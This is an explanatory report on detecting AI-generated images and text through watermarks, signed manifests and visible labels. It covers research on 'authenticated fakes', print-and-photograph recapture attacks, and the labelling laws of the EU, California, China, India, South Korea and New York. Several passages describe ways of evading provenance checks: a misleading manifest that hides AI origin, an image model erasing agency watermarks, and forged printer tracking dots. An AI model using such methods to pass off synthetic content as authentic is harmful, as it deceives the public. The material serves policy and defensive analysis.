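A watermark and a manifest can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, calls it an Integrity Clash when a valid manifest presents a picture as human work while the pixels carry an AI watermark. Both checks succeed because neither uses the other's result.

To show how easily this happens, the researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then signed each image with two manifests. One accurately recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other was misleading because it recorded only that a program called PhotoEditor had edited the image, and left out the field that would have disclosed AI. It contained no explicit claim that a person had made the image, and the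 researchers didn't have to break any cryptography to create it.

The researchers uploaded one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site labelled it as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but displayed a human edit and didn't mention AI when it carried the misleading one. In both cases, the only warning was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognised issuer would have removed that warning.

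Their proposed remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What the comparison reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No signal |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI from the watermark alone |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Authenticated fake |

The researchers counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of its bits were correct. They tested 3,500 images: 500 with neither a watermark nor a manifest, 500 with only a watermark, 500 with the honest manifest, and 2,000 with the misleading one. Of those 2,000, three groups of 500 had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing. The comparison classified every image correctly.

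The perfect score is largely due to how clearly the watermark separated the two groups of images. Unmarked images matched about 50% of the bits on average, and every marked image matched at least 90%, well above the 75% threshold. A photo of a print could score much closer to that threshold. The test also included no genuine camera photos with valid manifests, the pictures that a false accusation would harm. None of its 500 unmarked images was falsely detected, but that result is consistent with a true false-detection rate of up to about 0.6%.

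Comparing the two signals takes little effort, and some public tools already read both, though they don't necessarily reconcile the results. OpenAI returns separate results for Content Credentials and SynthID, tells developers to read them independently, and gives no overall verdict. Suppose the stranger's phone signs its photos and the poster carries OpenAI's watermark. The tool could report a trusted manifest from the phone's maker, no OpenAI credentials, and a detected SynthID mark. Users would have to work out how all three can be true.

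All three are accurate here, but under the proposed comparison the stranger's genuine photo would count as an "authenticated fake". The comparison was designed for a single picture with two conflicting histories, but the photo contains one picture inside another. A disagreement between a camera's manifest and a watermark is therefore a good reason to check where in the frame the watermark is, but not enough to call the photo fake.

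If the poster fills the whole frame, the same disagreement could expose a recapture attack, but only if the validator checks for it. In the procedure that Young and colleagues describe, a validator that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't check the watermark. They designed the procedure for files that a company signs online, and they urge more caution with signatures from offline devices. A validator that applied the procedure unchanged to a phone's signature would miss the one signal that could reveal the fake.

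Checking both signals every time would catch only some of these attacks. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 28 out of 100 AI pictures would still have a readable mark after someone printed them and photographed the prints with a signing camera. The other 72 would pass as authenticated content.

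## What do the laws demand of companies that generate content?

In the earlier example, 40% of AI pictures carried a readable mark, and 70% of those marks survived printing and photographing. Laws can affect both figures. If companies marked 90% of AI pictures and the marks survived equally well, finding no mark would lower the chance that the rally picture is AI-made from 50% to 27%, rather than 42%. But if companies used weaker marks and only 30% survived, the chance would again be 42%. A legal duty to mark pictures therefore does little to help identify AI-made posters unless the marks also have to be durable.

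### The European standard

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put machine-readable marks on the images, sound, video and text their systems generate and to make that content detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article doesn't mention printing, screens or cameras.

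The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in guidelines published on 20 July. A robust method still identifies AI content after common alterations and deliberate attacks. A method is technically feasible if companies can implement it with existing technology. The test is objective, so a small company can't cite its own lack of resources as an excuse. A company may take costs into account, however. The state of the art doesn't necessarily include experimental research.

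Providers must also give people who might see the content a way to detect the mark, which would include someone who sees it at a bus stop. Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The guidelines allow metadata alone in a few closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if technical measures stop the output from being captured or otherwise leaving the product. Read literally, that condition is almost impossible to meet, because a passenger can photograph the dashboard.

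### The Code of Practice

The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what companies that sign it will do. The final version came out on 10 June 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in July.

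Signing the Code is an easier way to demonstrate compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough, and the guidelines warn that these companies may receive more requests for information. The guidelines also suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's, so the Code is likely to influence them even if they never sign it.

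Signatories mark images, sound and video in at least two ways, with signed metadata and with an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. The poster's slogan is therefore exempt, and the 200-token leaflet in the earlier example is right at the limit.

The Code then lists alterations that the marks have to withstand. Some, such as compression and screenshots, change pixel values, and others, such as cropping and rotation, move the pixels. The list also includes "survival of the analogue hole", and the examples given are printing and scanning, re-recording sound, and filming a screen. The glossary defines the analogue hole as any process that turns digital content into analogue form and digitises it again. A photo of the poster fits that definition,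 although the Code's examples don't include photographing a print.

Printing was a late addition. In Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from December 2025, the list included cropping, compression and "screen capturing", but no printing or cameras. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, didn't include them either. Several other requirements became weaker between the first draft and the final version:

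| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing and recapture | Not listed | Listed |
| Robustness | "A high level" | "Intended performance levels" |
| Fingerprints or logs | Required where the other marks fall short | Optional |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Watermark built in during training | No separate requirement |
| Detectors that don't need a mark | Required of companies that supply models | Optional |
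| Research into better marks | Required of companies with the resources | Encouraged |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) calls the result "a mixed balance" because the final Code also tightened some duties. For the poster, the most important change is the removal of the fingerprint requirement, since a fingerprint can sometimes identify a picture whose watermark is unreadable.

The phrase "intended performance levels" is also vague, because the Code doesn't say what share of marks must survive a print. One company could aim for 95% and another for 20%. Companies must test under conditions that represent real use, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Authorities can review the tests and ask for documents. The Code doesn't require companies to publish their survival rates.

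### Which systems had until December

Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the EU market on or after that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, introduced that extension, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The extension has now ended, but unmarked pictures will remain in circulation for years. Providers don't have to go back and mark content their systems generated before 2 August, and an older system could also have lawfully produced an unmarked picture in October. If somebody printed either kind of picture next year, a detector would find no mark on the poster, even though the provider had broken no rule.

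### California's hidden disclosure

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers images, video and sound, but not text. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed their duties from January to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's date, as the National Law Review explains. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that these duties now apply.

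Companies must put a "latent disclosure", or hidden mark, in everything their systems create. The California Legislature requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the mark must convey the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, where feasible and reasonable. Companies must also offer users a visible label, which the law calls a "manifest disclosure" but which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest.

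Metadata alone seems a poor fit for this standard, since a screenshot removes it. A watermark that survives cropping and compression is clearly feasible. The law is less clear about printing. It doesn't list the alterations a mark must survive, and "difficult to remove" suggests a deliberate attempt to strip the mark, while printing loses the metadata without anyone intending it. A regulator or court would have to decide whether a mark that disappears whenever the picture is printed is difficult to remove.

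California also requires more information than the EU does, including a unique identifier. Under Article 50(2), a detector only has to be able to tell that AI made the picture. To recover a unique identifier, it has to read a whole payload, which is much harder from a photographed print than detecting that a mark is present.

AB 853 adds duties for other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users whether content carries standard provenance data that reliably identifies it as AI-generated or captured by a camera, and they must not knowingly strip that data if they can feasibly avoid it. From the same date, sites that host generative AI systems must not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025).

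The hosting rule could affect a poster made at home with a downloaded model, but the user could still switch the marking off. Even a watermark built into the model gives limited protection, because the model has to contain the watermarking key in some form, as Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged in their first draft.

AB 853 amends the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* to also cover makers of "capture devices", including cameras, phones and voice recorders, from 2028. New devices sold in the state must be able to add a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device and the time, and must do so by default, as far as this is feasible and follows widely adopted standards.

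### China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect in September 2025. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A Chinese provider can therefore meet the hidden-label requirement with metadata alone, which is lost when the content is printed.

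India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic content must embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. The rules allow a watermark but don't require one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to indicate that generative AI made their output. They may use a machine-readable mark if they also tell the user. The government has promised at least a year without fines.

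| Law | Who adds the mark | Hidden mark | Required durability | Start | Names printing or recapture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers | Any machine-readable mark | Robust, as far as feasible | August 2026, or December for older systems | Only in the Code |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Disclosure with a unique identifier | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible | August 2026 | No |
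| China's labelling measures | Services that generate content | Metadata | No set level, but malicious removal is illegal | September 2025 | No |
| India's intermediary rules | Services for creating synthetic content | Permanent metadata or another mechanism | Permanent, as far as feasible | February 2026 | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering generative AI | One permitted form of notice | No set level | January 2026 | No |

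### The duties at the print shop

Suppose the company behind the rally picture has followed the European Code and California's law in full. The file leaves the generator with signed metadata, a watermark and a unique identifier, and a free detector is available online.

| Duty | In the original file | In the stranger's photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed metadata | Present | Gone |
| Watermark | Readable | Perhaps detectable, if the photo is close and sharp |
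| Unique identifier | Readable | Readable only if nearly every bit survives |
| Free detector | Works | Still available, but useful only if the watermark survives |

Nobody has broken a rule. Under the Code, providers prohibit intentional removal of metadata in their terms of use, and a print shop doesn't remove it intentionally. The provider isn't automatically at fault either, because robustness is assessed by testing the marking system, not by what happens to each picture. All the marks are also assessed together. Printing leaves only the watermark, so a company whose metadata works perfectly could still have no working mark on the poster.

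The duty to provide a detector lasts longer. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. If it stops offering a detector, it must give the tool to the authorities. These rules matter for posters, which may hang for years after the company changes its watermark.

A checker also has to know whose detector to use, because California only requires each provider's tool to recognise that provider's own content. The Code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work together. Companies can do this in several ways, including a signposting watermark, a shared detector, and a common access method that sends a query to several companies' detectors. The last two would suit the poster better, because they don't need a second mark to survive on paper.

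### What a platform can preserve

When the stranger posts the photo on a large social media site, California's rule against stripping provenance data doesn't help, because the photo has no data from the original file. The rule covers data that follows widely adopted standards, which probably excludes a company's own watermark. If so, the platform wouldn't have to look for the watermark, even though it's the only signal that might have survived.

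European law requires even less of platforms here, since the Code and the guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks. The guidelines also suggest that the largest platforms could use machine-readable marks to meet their separate duty to reduce risks such as disinformation. If these platforms ran watermark detectors on uploads, they could find a mark in the stranger's photo even though its metadata was missing.

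China's measures go further by requiring platforms to label content without metadata as suspected synthetic content if they find other signs that AI made it. A watermark in the photo could be such a sign, but a platform would need a detector that recognises it.

If the stranger's phone signed the photo, a platform that follows California's rule would preserve the phone's record and show it to users, which would make a fake that fills the frame more convincing. Signed photos will become more common after 2028, when new cameras and phones start adding these records by default.

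A California State Assembly committee described the plan behind the law in three steps: mark AI content, label all "real" recordings, and make platforms display the labels so that users can tell the two apart. The stranger's photo is a problem for this plan because it belongs in both groups. The plan would work better for the poster if platforms also checked camera-signed photos for AI watermarks.

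Preserving metadata can still help indirectly. If the organiser also posted the original file and the platform kept its manifest, somebody could find that copy with an image search and read the full record. This would work even if the watermark didn't survive on paper, as long as the search recognised the picture.

### The dispute over feasibility

Young and colleagues at Microsoft argue that policy should promote methods that are ready to use, and raise expectations "incrementally" as companies become able to deploy better ones at scale. They also ask for rules that accommodate different technical circumstances.

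Their clearest example of something infeasible is high-confidence provenance from an ordinary offline camera. They conclude that trustworthy records need a secure enclave, an isolated part of the device's hardware that protects the signing process. California's 2028 rule covers a much wider range of devices, including simple voice recorders, but it requires a record only as far as feasible, and the record doesn't have to be high-confidence. A cheap camera might therefore comply by producing a weakly protected record, which viewers could trust too much.

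The feasibility clauses in EU, Californian and Indian law already excuse companies from doing the impossible. The remaining dispute is over who decides what is possible, and on what evidence. Microsoft has to follow these laws, so it has an interest in lenient requirements, though its researchers recommend stricter security than the laws do.

If feasibility depends on what companies already do, a law may never improve their practices. Under the Commission's guidelines, a method belongs to the state of the art once people accept it as good practice. But companies have little reason to adopt a print-resistant watermark before the law requires one. StegaStamp showed in 2019 that training against simulated camera damage helps marks survive on paper. A company that hasn't tried such training has little basis for calling it infeasible.

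The Code partly breaks this circle by naming printing and scanning. The guidelines treat an approved code as aligned with the state of the art, so a provider would struggle to argue that current technology cannot make a mark that survives a flatbed scan. Feasibility and cost still limit the duty. The March draft warned that operational constraints "cannot be used to circumvent compliance" with the marking and detection measures. The final version mentions the constraints but omits the warning.

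Physics also limits what ambitious standards can achieve, since a fine watermark can't be read on a distant billboard. A strict requirement might even do harm if companies met it by lowering their detection thresholds and accepting more false alarms. It makes more sense to require that signals survive flat scans and close, sharp photos first, and harder conditions as methods improve.

### What a print-and-camera test would add

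A separate test would stop good digital results from hiding bad physical ones. Suppose a company tests 20 alterations, and its detector finds 99.9% of marks after each of 19 digital ones but only 10% after printing and photographing. The average is still 95.4%. The Code doesn't tell companies to report each alteration separately, so a regulator who saw only the average could easily miss the problem.

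A regulator could require a system to detect the watermark in at least 90% of 300 close photos, each of a different print, at a stated false positive rate. A system that truly detects 95% would almost always pass, and one that detects 80% would almost never pass. The printing and photography would cost little compared with developing a watermark. The test would have to include unmarked prints to measure false positives, and several printers and phones so that a company couldn't tune its watermark to a single pair.

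The larger drawback could be lower image quality. The simple pixel model from earlier gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose a faint 100-bit watermark changes each pixel by about 2 levels out of 255, and a detector reads 70% of its bits from a photographed print. The table shows what happens as the company strengthens the watermark. A photo counts as detected if at least 74 bits match, the stricter threshold used earlier.

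| Pattern strength | Typical change per pixel | PSNR | Bit accuracy on the print | Marks detected | All 100 bits right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 42 dB | 70% | 22% | Practically never |
| 1.6 times | 3 | 38 dB | 80% | 94% | Practically never |
| 2.4 times | 5 | 34 dB | 90% | Almost 100% | 0.003% |
| 4.4 times | 9 | 29 dB | 99% | Almost 100% | 37% |

In this model, a pattern 60% stronger would meet a 90% detection requirement, and the EU's basic duty requires only detection. Recovering California's unique identifier would require a much stronger pattern. Image quality in the last row is close to that of StegaStamp, which had the most visible flaws in Google's comparison. Even at that strength, the detector would usually need error correction to read the whole identifier.

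Real costs could be higher or lower. A stronger pattern doesn't help much if the detector is misaligned or glare covers the poster. But better training and alignment can improve detection without making the mark more visible, so a company should try those first. It could also use the stronger pattern only in files that users export at print size.

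## Can the people who print or display AI content label it instead?

A watermark that survives printing only helps people who run a detector, and most people who see a rally poster at a bus stop won't. If the poster had "AI-generated" printed in one corner, they could read the label themselves. So could anyone who saw a stranger's photo of the poster, as long as the photo included that corner.

A label survives printing and photographing because it doesn't have to be hidden. Its letters are much larger than a halftone dot. Black letters on white can differ from their background by 200 brightness levels, while a faint watermark changes each pixel by about 2. Large letters usually stay readable in a blurred or tilted photo, but not in one taken from too far away.

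### How far away a label works

People with normal eyesight can read letters about 1.5 millimetres tall for every metre of distance. In a photo, letters must be roughly 8 pixels tall to be readable. At a distance of d metres, the phone in the earlier examples captures 3,072/d pixels per metre of wall, so letters h metres tall are readable in its photos from up to about 384h metres away. If a website shrinks the photo to 1,024 pixels wide, that distance falls to a quarter.

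| Height of the letters | Readable on the wall from | Readable in the full-size photo from | Readable after the website shrinks it from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 mm (capitals in 12-point type) | 2 m | 1.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 cm | 14 m | 8 m | 2 m |
| 5 cm | 34 m | 19 m | 5 m |

A label that everybody at the bus stop can read may therefore be a smudge in the photo that everybody else sees.

Labels are also easy to remove. The organiser can crop the label out before printing the picture, and the stranger can crop it out of the photo by accident. Software can also paint over a label. According to Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures*, Reddit users found in 2025 that a Google image model would erase the visible marks that agencies such as Getty Images put on their photos, though it left a tiny mark of its own in the corner.

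Printed labels are also easy to forge. Anyone can print "AI-generated" on a photograph of a real rally to discredit it, and because the words carry no signature, a reader can't tell who added them. People who make fakes to deceive have no reason to label them, so labeling depends mostly on honest publishers and on laws that give others a reason to comply.

### Who has to label a poster in Europe

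Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, without the extension that older systems got for machine-readable marks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that deployers who ignore the duty risk the same fines as providers.

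A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. DLA Piper calls "existing" the key word, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A rally that never happened therefore counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, one of the Commission's examples, doesn't.

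Deployers also have to consider who is likely to see the picture, including children and older people who might be fooled more easily. Almost anyone might see a poster in the street. Deployers don't have to allow for third parties spreading the picture beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee, but someone who puts up a striking poster in a city should expect passers-by to photograph it.

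The people who print and display the picture usually have no duty to label it. The guidelines exclude anyone who only passes on content that others made, and give web hosts, platforms and broadcasters as examples. Print shops and billboard owners seem to be in the same position.

| Who is involved | Who has to label the poster |
| --- | --- |
| An employee of a campaign group generates the picture at work | The group, not the employee |
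| An advertising agency generates it, and the client has no say in how the agency uses AI | The agency, not the client |
| A print shop prints a finished file | Probably not the print shop |
| A company rents out the billboard | Probably not that company |
| Somebody makes the picture purely for personal, non-professional use | Nobody |

The exemption in the last row leaves a large gap, because the guidelines apply it even to deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity. It's less clear whether the exemption covers an unpaid activist, because the use has to be both personal and non-professional, and a political poster is arguably not personal.

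The Commission encourages businesses the rule doesn't cover to preserve labels and help people recognise AI content. A print shop could do this easily by asking customers whether AI made the picture, but it would have to trust their answer or run a detector on the file.

If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer still has to disclose the deepfake, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a picture is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies, so the organiser couldn't avoid a normal label by calling the rally poster a work of art. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime need no label.

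Whether an advertisement counts as a deepfake has to be judged case by case. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake if it doesn't mislead people about the car, but an AI image on a package can be one if it makes the product look better than it is.

### The leaflet

AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A leaflet about a political rally would probably qualify. A slogan on a poster might be too short to need a label, because the guidelines exclude short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.

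The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review has to cover the substance, not just the spelling, and include at least a fact-check. If the organiser has AI rewrite part of the leaflet after the review, the exception no longer applies. The responsible person or organisation should be easy to identify, and the guidelines suggest naming them in a printed publication's colophon, the note giving publication details.

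A reader who finds no AI label on a leaflet therefore learns very little about who wrote it, because the organiser may have followed the rules even if a model wrote every word.

### What the European label looks like

The second section of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how deployers who sign it will label their content. About 190 organisations, including providers, had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

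The main element of the icons is the capital letters "AI". Bontcheva and colleagues include free icons that say "AI + GENERATED" or "AI + MODIFIED", and a basic one for deployers who want to add their own text. Signatories can instead use their own design if it meets the same specifications. As CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* points out, using the official icon doesn't by itself prove compliance.

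The label normally has to be part of the content, or appear to be, and people must be able to recognise it immediately without doing anything. The Code suggests placing it in the top right corner of an image. These rules cover both offline and online media. They set no minimum size. A label only has to be clear and distinguishable in its context, so a billboard ought to need much larger letters than a leaflet.

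People looking at the poster can easily see a label in the corner, but a photo of the poster may not include it, because the corners are the first part to fall outside the frame. A label that overlapped the crowd would be harder to crop out. The Code does address later copying for video. Signatories repeat the label at regular intervals where possible, partly so that it appears in screenshots and clips. The Code also encourages them to show the label throughout, which would suit a digital billboard, since people walk past at any moment.

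For audio, signatories put a short spoken disclaimer at the start and, where appropriate, repeat a reminder. Someone who records ten seconds of a loudspeaker announcement could easily miss both.

Labels at art exhibitions are the least likely to appear in photos. The Code allows a gallery to disclose a deepfake at the entrance, on the ticket or in a leaflet. This informs visitors, but a photo of the picture on the wall will carry no label.

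### Rules in China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures also require AI services to put visible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public. The accompanying technical standard sets the minimum height of the label text on an image at 5% of the image's shorter side. Because the label is part of the image, it scales with the print, so the text on the metre-wide poster would be at least 5 centimetres tall (last row of the table above).

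Users can ask a Chinese service for an unlabelled file if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. People who publish AI content online must declare it, but the Chinese measures don't set out a similar duty for people who put up a poster.

India's 2026 rules require services that create synthetic content to label it prominently. A draft required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that figure from the final version. South Korea requires AI companies to tell users clearly when an output is hard to distinguish from reality, but allows some flexibility for artistic works.

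In all three countries, the main duty to label AI content falls on the companies that provide the AI service or the online platform. Their labels appear on paper only if the user prints the file unchanged.

### Advertising and election rules that cover print

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires businesses that create an advertisement for goods or services to disclose conspicuously when it contains a "synthetic performer". A synthetic performer is a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any real person. The rule applies "in any medium or media", so it covers posters and billboards.

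The law applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic. It exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself does. It also exempts businesses that publish other people's advertisements, explicitly including newspapers, magazines, billboards and transit advertising. As in Europe, the owner of a bus stop therefore has no duty to check the advertisements displayed there.

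Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) lists several gaps in the law. The law doesn't specify the disclosure's wording, size or position, or whether background figures count, which would matter for a picture of a crowd. It also doesn't define what counts as one violation, although the penalty is $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each later one. An advertiser with 500 unlabelled posters could owe $1,000 if the campaign is one violation, or about $2.5 million if each poster counts separately. As of the end of August 2026, the firm knew of no official guidance on the law and no major lawsuit challenging it.

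The rally poster probably falls outside New York's rule because it doesn't advertise goods or services. Election laws come closer to covering it. Florida, for example, requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. On printed material, the disclaimer must be in bold type of at least 12 points. That size is reasonable for a leaflet, but on a poster passers-by could read it only within about 2 metres. The law also requires the disclaimer to be prominent, so a campaign might need larger type on a billboard.

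The EU's regulation on political advertising covers print too, but its label identifies the sponsor and needn't mention AI.

### Google makes its visible mark optional

On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users switch off the visible mark on images, videos and music from its Gemini app. The invisible SynthID watermark and the C2PA metadata stay in the file. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) reports that the option was among the ten most popular requests when Josh Woodward, a Google executive, asked users for their biggest complaints. In TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026), Woodward describes the change as a balance between "creative control and safety".

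That's a fair argument for a file that stays online, because a checker can still look for the metadata and SynthID. But printing removes the metadata and may make SynthID unreadable. A user who switches off the visible mark removes the only signal of the three that passers-by can read and that is almost certain to print.

Losing the mark matters less if it was only a small logo in the corner, because people learn nothing from a logo they don't recognise, and it is easy to crop out.

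Gemini users can't hide the visible watermarks where the law requires them, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI-generated media* (2026). EU law probably doesn't require them, since it leaves visible labels to deployers. A European company that switches the watermark off and prints a deepfake therefore has to add its own label.

### Codes and dots that a printer adds

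The print shop could also add a machine-readable mark, such as a QR code containing the web address of the picture's C2PA manifest. Like a watermark's payload, the code includes check data, so at the highest error-correction setting it still works even if up to about 30% of the code is damaged. Because the code doesn't have to be invisible, it is much easier to read from paper than a watermark is.

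The code's size still limits how far away a phone can read it. An address of about 40 characters fits in a code of 29 by 29 modules. If the phone needs two camera pixels per module, it can read a code 5 centimetres wide from up to about 2.6 metres away.

The code shows only that somebody chose to print that address. The manifest it leads to may be genuine and correctly signed but belong to another picture. A forger could copy the code from a newspaper's authentic photograph and print it beside the fake rally. People who scanned it would see the mismatch if the web page showed the original photograph, but not if it just said "verified". A vandal could also cover the code with a sticker whose code leads somewhere else.

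A signed barcode contains a digital signature and the statement itself, for example that a named company generated the picture on a certain date. An app that knows the signer's public key can check the signature offline, so the check doesn't depend on a manifest store staying in operation. But a signed barcode needs more room, because a typical signature takes up 64 bytes. A code that holds 150 bytes in all has 49 by 49 modules, which cuts the reading distance at the same printed size to about 1.6 metres.

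The signature makes the statement hard to alter, but a photocopy of the barcode is still valid next to any picture. The EU's digital COVID certificates were also signed codes, and inspectors dealt with copying by comparing the name in the code with the holder's identity document. A barcode for pictures could include a fingerprint of the picture, which the app could compare with the camera image. A 64-bit fingerprint would add only 8 bytes and would detect a code pasted onto a different picture, though perhaps not a small edit to the picture.

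Neither kind of code would satisfy Article 50(4) by itself. The Commission says people must be able to understand the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, and scanning a code requires both. A code could still accompany a label. The Code's signatories plan to look into an interactive second layer for the EU icon that would show provenance data and what AI changed. A QR code is the obvious way to offer that on paper.

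Many colour laser printers already add a pattern of tiny yellow dots across each page automatically. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model and found that the dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The printer would add the same kind of dots to any page, so they help trace where a page was printed but don't show whether a picture on it was made with AI.

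An investigator could use a printer's tracking dots to find the printer and ask its owner for the file. A passerby's photo of the print wouldn't help, because the dots are only about a tenth of a millimetre wide. In a phone photo, each dot is about one pixel wide from 30 centimetres away and a tenth of a pixel wide from 3 metres. Shops also tend to print large posters on inkjet machines, which generally don't add these dots.

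In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released software that hides a printer's dot pattern by adding extra dots. It can also print a pattern of the user's choice, so a forger could make a page appear to come from somebody else's printer.

### What people make of AI labels

Before choosing its icons, the EU tested designs on people in several member states. Bontcheva and colleagues report that all the designs were easy to notice, but that those with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Code's summary gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. The result still favours words over a bare logo, and a poster has room for them.

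People may notice a label but misunderstand it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that reviewed the evidence for the EU, warns that a generic AI label can confuse people. When researchers labelled news headlines as AI-generated, readers became more sceptical because they assumed that no human had supervised the work. Similarly, if a poster for a real concert uses an AI picture of a crowd, a label may make some people wonder whether the concert is real. The Code's label is meant to show only that the content is artificial, not whether people should trust it.

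People may also wrongly assume that unlabelled content is human work, though AlgoSoc presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. The best-known experimental evidence concerns warnings about false news. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share 36% of the false headlines without warnings, compared with 30% in a group that saw no warnings. Those warnings were about truth rather than AI involvement, so AI labels could have a larger or smaller effect.

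Labelling would justify some extra trust in unlabelled pictures. Suppose 20 out of 100 posters show AI pictures, and half of those 20 are labelled. Of the 90 unlabelled posters, 10 show AI pictures, so the chance that an unlabelled poster shows one is 11%, down from 20% without labelling. If 90% of the AI posters were labelled, the chance would fall to about 2%. But the unlabelled AI posters would include most of those made to deceive, and people used to labels might be less careful with them.

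None of these studies appears to have tested a label on a poster, package or billboard, or in a photograph of one. People usually glance at posters while doing something else, so labels that were highly noticeable in the EU's tests may not be on the street. In a simple, direct test, researchers could display the same AI picture at a bus stop with and without the icon and ask people leaving the stop whether they thought the event shown was real. They could then ask the same question of others who had seen only a passer-by's photo of the poster.
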